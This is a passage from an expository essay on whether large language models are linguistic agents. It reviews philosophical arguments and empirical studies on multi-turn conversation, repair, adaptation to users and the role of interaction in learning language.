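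Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann set a much higher standard for understanding language, although they start from a view of language similar to Gregoromichelaki's. Birhane and Gregoromichelaki, with 26 others, wrote *Beyond single-mindedness* (2023), which urges cognitive scientists to start from interaction instead of the individual mind. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Birhane and McGann argue that language is a way of acting, which no collection of data can capture completely, and that LLMs are not linguistic agents as people are. They argue that the models have no body, do not participate in shared activity, and lack precariousness, the condition of a living being that has to keep itself going and can come to harm.

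Birhane and McGann illustrate the point with "algospeak", the altered vocabulary that social media users adopt to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". Users invent these words because they have something to lose, such as their audience or their accounts. A model can learn "unalive" from their posts, but it had no such reason to invent it.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills name some of the same deficits as Birhane and McGann, but do not accept their premise that a linguistic agent must be a living being with something at stake. They want to abandon "human exceptionalism" and recognise "nonbiological forms of agency". Gregoromichelaki was closer to Birhane and McGann's position in August 2022, when her list of what AI systems lacked still included values.

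Birhane and McGann's premise largely settles the question whatever a model can do, since better performance would not give it a life to lose. Gregoromichelaki and Mills leave more room for evidence, but their view also gives the shopping list some agency. They do not claim that LLMs are agents in the way people are, and the deficits they name suggest that they would deny it. The remaining dispute is whether something with nothing at stake can have any agency, even a smaller share than people have.

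## Is live interaction a lasting gap in language models?

There is no known published reply to Gregoromichelaki and Mills's 2025 article. PhilArchive lists no citations of it, though such records are often incomplete. But other researchers have studied the things the article says LLMs lack: a setting in which to work out meanings with users, learning during use, and a body. Their results vary considerably. Models do worse when a request arrives over several messages, but fairly modest training can remove most of that loss. There is less evidence on repair, and models still largely lack learning during use.

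### Requests that arrive in pieces

People seldom put everything they want into one message. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested how LLMs handle this by having another LLM play a user who reveals a task bit by bit. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec report that the fifteen leading models in that test did 39% worse on average than when they received the same information at once. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts the drop at about 30%.

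Take a school maths problem about the cost of a class trip. In the "full" version of the test, the model gets the problem as written. In the "concat" version, it gets the same facts as a bullet list in one message. In the "sharded" version, the user first asks what the trip will cost, then mentions the number of children in a second message, the bus fare in a third, and so on. The bullet list makes it possible to split the loss into two parts, as *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) does for systems that search documents to answer questions:

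P<sub>full</sub> − P<sub>sharded</sub> = (P<sub>full</sub> − P<sub>concat</sub>) + (P<sub>concat</sub> − P<sub>sharded</sub>)

P is the average accuracy score. The first bracket is the drop from rewording the question, and the second is the drop from spreading it over several turns. In these systems, rewording caused much of the drop because it led to worse searches. Spreading the question out sometimes recovered part of that loss, since the system could search again after each message. Without search, spreading the question out alone lowered the score by 1.5 points out of 100. This is much less than Laban and colleagues found, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the task.

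Stronger models have also shown this gap. *TurnWise* (2026) compares each model's performance over several turns with its own performance on single prompts, so that strong general ability doesn't mask a weakness in conversation. GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

The sharded tests show a concrete failure, which Gregoromichelaki and Mills's article does not. They also separate interaction from other possible causes. A model that solves the problem from a bullet list has the knowledge and arithmetic it needs, so if it fails on the same problem in conversation, the conversation caused the failure.

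Chen and colleagues trace much of the failure to answering too early. The model fills in missing details with assumptions and then keeps them when the real details arrive. They add that standard training encourages this by rewarding the very next reply. Someone who rates one reply at a time may well prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question about the bus fare. So the human feedback that LLMs learn from can make them worse at conversation.

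### Closing the gap by training

Chen and colleagues' remedy has two stages. First, they train a model on example conversations in which it holds off while information is missing, asks for specific details once it can tell what they are, and answers at the end. This makes the model too hesitant. In the second stage, they run the same model on two versions of each problem. The "teacher" sees the bullet list, while the "student" sees the conversation, including its own earlier replies. Training then pulls the student's probabilities for each piece of the final answer towards the teacher's, by minimising

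L = (1/|Y|) Σ<sub>t∈Y</sub> D<sub>JS</sub>(p<sub>t</sub><sup>teacher</sup> ‖ p<sub>t</sub><sup>student</sup>)

Here Y is the set of positions in the answer, each p is a distribution over possible next pieces of text, and D<sub>JS</sub> (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two distributions are. The model already does well on the bullet list, so it doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

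They tried this on five openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and phi-4. Before training, accuracy on sharded maths problems was at least 31% lower than on the single-message versions. Training recovered 75–100% of this loss and brought the models to 92–100% of their original single-message performance. Their conversations also used up to a third less text. With at most six more hours of computing on one A100 chip, most of the improvement carried over to writing database queries and calling software tools.

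On this evidence, the gap has narrowed, at least for small models. The models learned from simulated conversations, and their weights were fixed again before the test, so narrowing the gap required neither a body nor learning during use.

However, the test uses a rather easy kind of conversation by Gregoromichelaki's standards. The user's messages must add up to a complete instruction. Chen and colleagues write this condition as I(q) = ⋃ I(u<sub>i</sub>), where the single prompt q contains exactly the information in all the user's messages u<sub>i</sub> together. This is close to the code model, with the message sent in parts. The chemistry tutorial doesn't fit the condition because there was no complete instruction to divide up. The tutor brought in the platypus only after an earlier cue had failed.

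Chen and colleagues' remedy also teaches nearly the opposite of incremental processing, in which people start to interpret and respond before they have heard everything and adjust when they turn out to be wrong. On that view, an early guess is harmless as long as the speaker can give it up, but the first stage of the remedy teaches models to wait. The second stage gives the model some practice in recovering, because it trains the model to reach a good answer after its own imperfect replies, but the user in these conversations never objects to anything.

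*Intent Mismatch* makes a related criticism of the original benchmark, whose simulated users are passive and don't correct a model's false assumptions. A real customer who saw the wrong bus fare would probably say so. The paper tests rewriting the user's input before the model answers, which recovers much of the lost performance across a range of LLMs. If both speakers are responsible for repair, as Gregoromichelaki and her co-authors hold, a test in which the user never corrects the model may exaggerate how often models go wrong with real people. Such a test also can't measure how well a model uses a correction.

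### Repair and timing

In 2017, Igor Shalyminov, Arash Eshghi and Oliver Lemon tested repair more directly by adding hesitations, restarts and self-corrections to the bAbI dialogues. The accuracy of a memory network, a neural design older than today's LLMs, fell sharply. A current chatbot is unlikely to misunderstand "a table for four, sorry, five", because its training text contains many such corrections.

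Corrections by the other speaker are harder. In 2024, Javier Chiyah-Garcia, Alessandro Suglia and Eshghi used a task with blocks to test models that handle both pictures and text. A user gives an ambiguous instruction, the partner misunderstands it, and the user corrects the partner. All the models were significantly worse than people at responding to the correction. Models also seem to start too few repairs. In 2025, Omar Shaikh and colleagues found that LLMs asked for clarification about a third as often as people.

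The last finding concerns conversational grounding, which means checking that both sides understand each other well enough to go on. Chen and colleagues show that training can make a model ask more questions. But when a model asks for a missing bus fare, the kind of information needed is already clear, which wasn't true for the student who said "Pardon?" to "a duck billed". It is an open question whether the strongest models of late 2026 handle that kind of trouble as people do, and the 2024 result is too old to settle it.

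Progress on timing has been clearer. Ordinary chat programs can't interrupt mid-sentence, but Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, processes the user's voice and its own in parallel, so it can listen while it talks. In principle, this makes interruption possible, but hearing overlapping speech doesn't guarantee that a model will come in at the right point or with the right word.

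### Adapting, remembering and learning

Gregoromichelaki and Mills accept that LLMs adapt temporarily within a context window. One sign of adaptation is reusing a partner's words, which some models do more than people. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compares human replies with those of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, using measures that include "token novelty", on which a lower score means closer adaptation to the partner's wording.

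| Source of replies | Token novelty |
| --- | --- |
| Random baseline | 0.789 |
| People | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained only to predict text | 0.676 |
| Llama 3 70B, with further training as an assistant | 0.730 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained only to predict text | 0.670 |
| Gemma 3 12B, with further training as an assistant | 0.760 |

The models trained only to predict text stuck much more closely to their partner's words than people did. Further training brought Llama nearer to the human score and Gemma almost exactly onto it. So the models do adapt to a partner, and more adaptation isn't always better. The maze players went beyond copying each other's words by making up a new way of talking, which they kept because it worked.

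A model also has to find the right part of a long history and use it correctly. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants that work with text and images still base their answers on the right earlier evidence as the state of the conversation changes. GPT-5 succeeded in all three states in 76 of 100 cases, and its retention score was 94%. Claude-4.5-Haiku, a smaller model, scored 73.9%. As the conversation changed, a growing share of Haiku's mistakes were confusions about where evidence came from rather than refusals to answer. Both models sometimes used tools to look up earlier events.

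Such look-ups can provide some of what Gregoromichelaki and Mills mean by learning during use, so the gap has narrowed for facts and private conventions. With stored notes, a tutoring program could reuse the platypus with another student, or an abbreviation such as "ATG" a month later.

But a note doesn't make the tutor any better at tutoring. On Beer's view, people's skills change as they use them. Chen and colleagues' models acquire a skill in a training run that ends before anyone talks to them, so the deficit described in the 2025 article remains. But it matters less than the article implies for at least one common failure, which a single round of training largely fixed.

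### Is using language possible without interaction?

In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a long exchange on what linguists can learn from LLMs, and interaction was one of the points in dispute. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) opened the exchange in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* by arguing that LLMs support usage-based theories of language. In these theories, people build up a grammar from patterns in the language they encounter, without needing innate rules. LLMs also learn a good deal of grammar from patterns.

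Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues object in their commentary, *No usage-based linguistics without language use*, that this leaves out most of what usage-based linguists care about. They argue that a language is a probability distribution over strings for an LLM, but a way of acting in the social world for people. They conclude that LLMs remain "poor objects of linguistic inquiry" from this point of view. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) also denies that statistical models put usage-based linguistics into practice.

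One of Bunzeck and colleagues' examples comes from a 2019 comparison of Finnish and Polish children with a computational model. The children heard verbs in the "you" form very often, but they produced the "I" form earlier and more accurately. The model followed the frequencies and produced the "you" form first. Children are often addressed as "you", but they have a lot to say about themselves. This fits Gregoromichelaki's claim that grammar involves the roles of speaker and addressee, the same roles that make "myself?" correct when Bob says it. But the model was not an LLM, and chatbots use "I" and "you" without trouble. The example shows that the children and the model learned differently, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to use the forms.

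Their other evidence gives more reason to doubt that interaction will fix the problem. Bunzeck and colleagues report that most attempts to reward small language models for communicating successfully lowered their scores on linguistic tests and made their text worse. They suspect that realistic language use is at odds with current designs. But elsewhere in their commentary, they criticise linguistic tests for detaching language from its use. If such tests don't measure use, a lower score need not mean that the model has become worse at it. The decline in the text is harder to dismiss, but results from small models trained on little data may not apply to large ones.

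Gary Lupyan takes the opposite view in *Large language models have learned to use language*. Lupyan points out that a five-year-old can use language very well without being able to diagram a sentence, and argues that machines should be judged the same way: "What counts is use!" By that standard LLMs succeed, since they converse well enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. Lupyan also describes models trained only on text as "lousy conversationalists", although they know an enormous amount. The public took little interest in GPT-3 until further training turned it into ChatGPT.

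Lupyan agrees with Bunzeck and colleagues that use is what matters, but they disagree about what counts as use. Lupyan's list includes working out what others think, sharing goals so that people can collaborate, and persuading others. A machine can do these things to some degree through conversation alone. But passing a Turing test is weaker evidence than it seems for the skills Gregoromichelaki has in mind, because a cooperative human partner can do most of the repairing, as A does with the octopus.

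Jennifer Culbertson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith offer a way to reconcile some of this. In their experiments, people learn a miniature language and pass it on to the next learner, over several simulated generations. If the learners never have to communicate with it, the language becomes simpler and more predictable until it is little use for communicating. They suggest that LLMs may produce human-like language because the people who wrote the training text had things to communicate, even if the models don't. This resembles Gregoromichelaki and Mills's view that text is a record of past interaction. It also implies that a model could learn a useful language from text but be unable to keep it useful.

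### A present limit or a permanent one?

Futrell and Mahowald's reply to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), rejects the inference that models trained on strings can represent only strings. They argue that people learn language from sound, yet no one concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound. This comparison is a good reply to the claim that LLMs can't learn grammatical structure, but it does little to answer Bunzeck and colleagues, whose main complaint is about what the models do with language.

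Futrell and Mahowald are "sympathetic to much of" that complaint and agree that there is "something off" about learning only from which words occur together. But they regard the lack of interaction as a feature of particular training methods and warn against treating today's limits as permanent. As a precedent, they cite Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 attack on an early neural network that learned English past tenses. Much of the attack concerned the network's odd way of coding sounds, which later networks dropped.

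Lack of interaction may be harder to remove, because it concerns where a system's experience comes from rather than how it encodes its input. Futrell and Mahowald nevertheless suggest using human feedback, interaction between several models, and tasks tied to something outside language. They expect AI agents to be especially informative, since an agent that helps someone write a program has a goal and gets feedback on whether the program runs. Chen and colleagues' results support the general idea that training matters. But feedback on single replies seems to encourage the premature answers that make models worse in conversation, so the feedback has to cover the whole conversation.

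Gregoromichelaki and Mills also deny that AI faces a limit in principle, but they set a different standard for overcoming the present limit. A model that learned from millions of simulated conversations and then stopped learning could meet Futrell and Mahowald's standard. It would still lack the ability Gregoromichelaki and Mills find in people to keep learning as they talk. Bunzeck and colleagues are closer to Gregoromichelaki and Mills on what models lack, but they have a different view of meaning. They write that social interaction provides "the mapping of meaning to form", while Gregoromichelaki and Mills don't think meaning and form are separate things to map.

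The three sides also disagree about the role of the body. Futrell and Mahowald expect pictures, sound and other inputs to provide much of what text lacks, while Gregoromichelaki and Mills want a system that acts on the physical world and learns from what happens. An experiment that Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind describes in another commentary gives the second view some support. Agents that learned a classification task by interacting with a 3D environment were good at understanding new combinations of familiar words, while agents that learned it from 2D images of that environment were much worse. Both groups connected words to what they saw, so seeing alone doesn't explain the difference.

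These were small agents in a virtual world that was also richer than the images. Ordinary chatbots still have no body, but the experiment doesn't show that they need a physical one, since a simulated environment was enough. It also doesn't test whether acting in a world would make a large model better at conversation.
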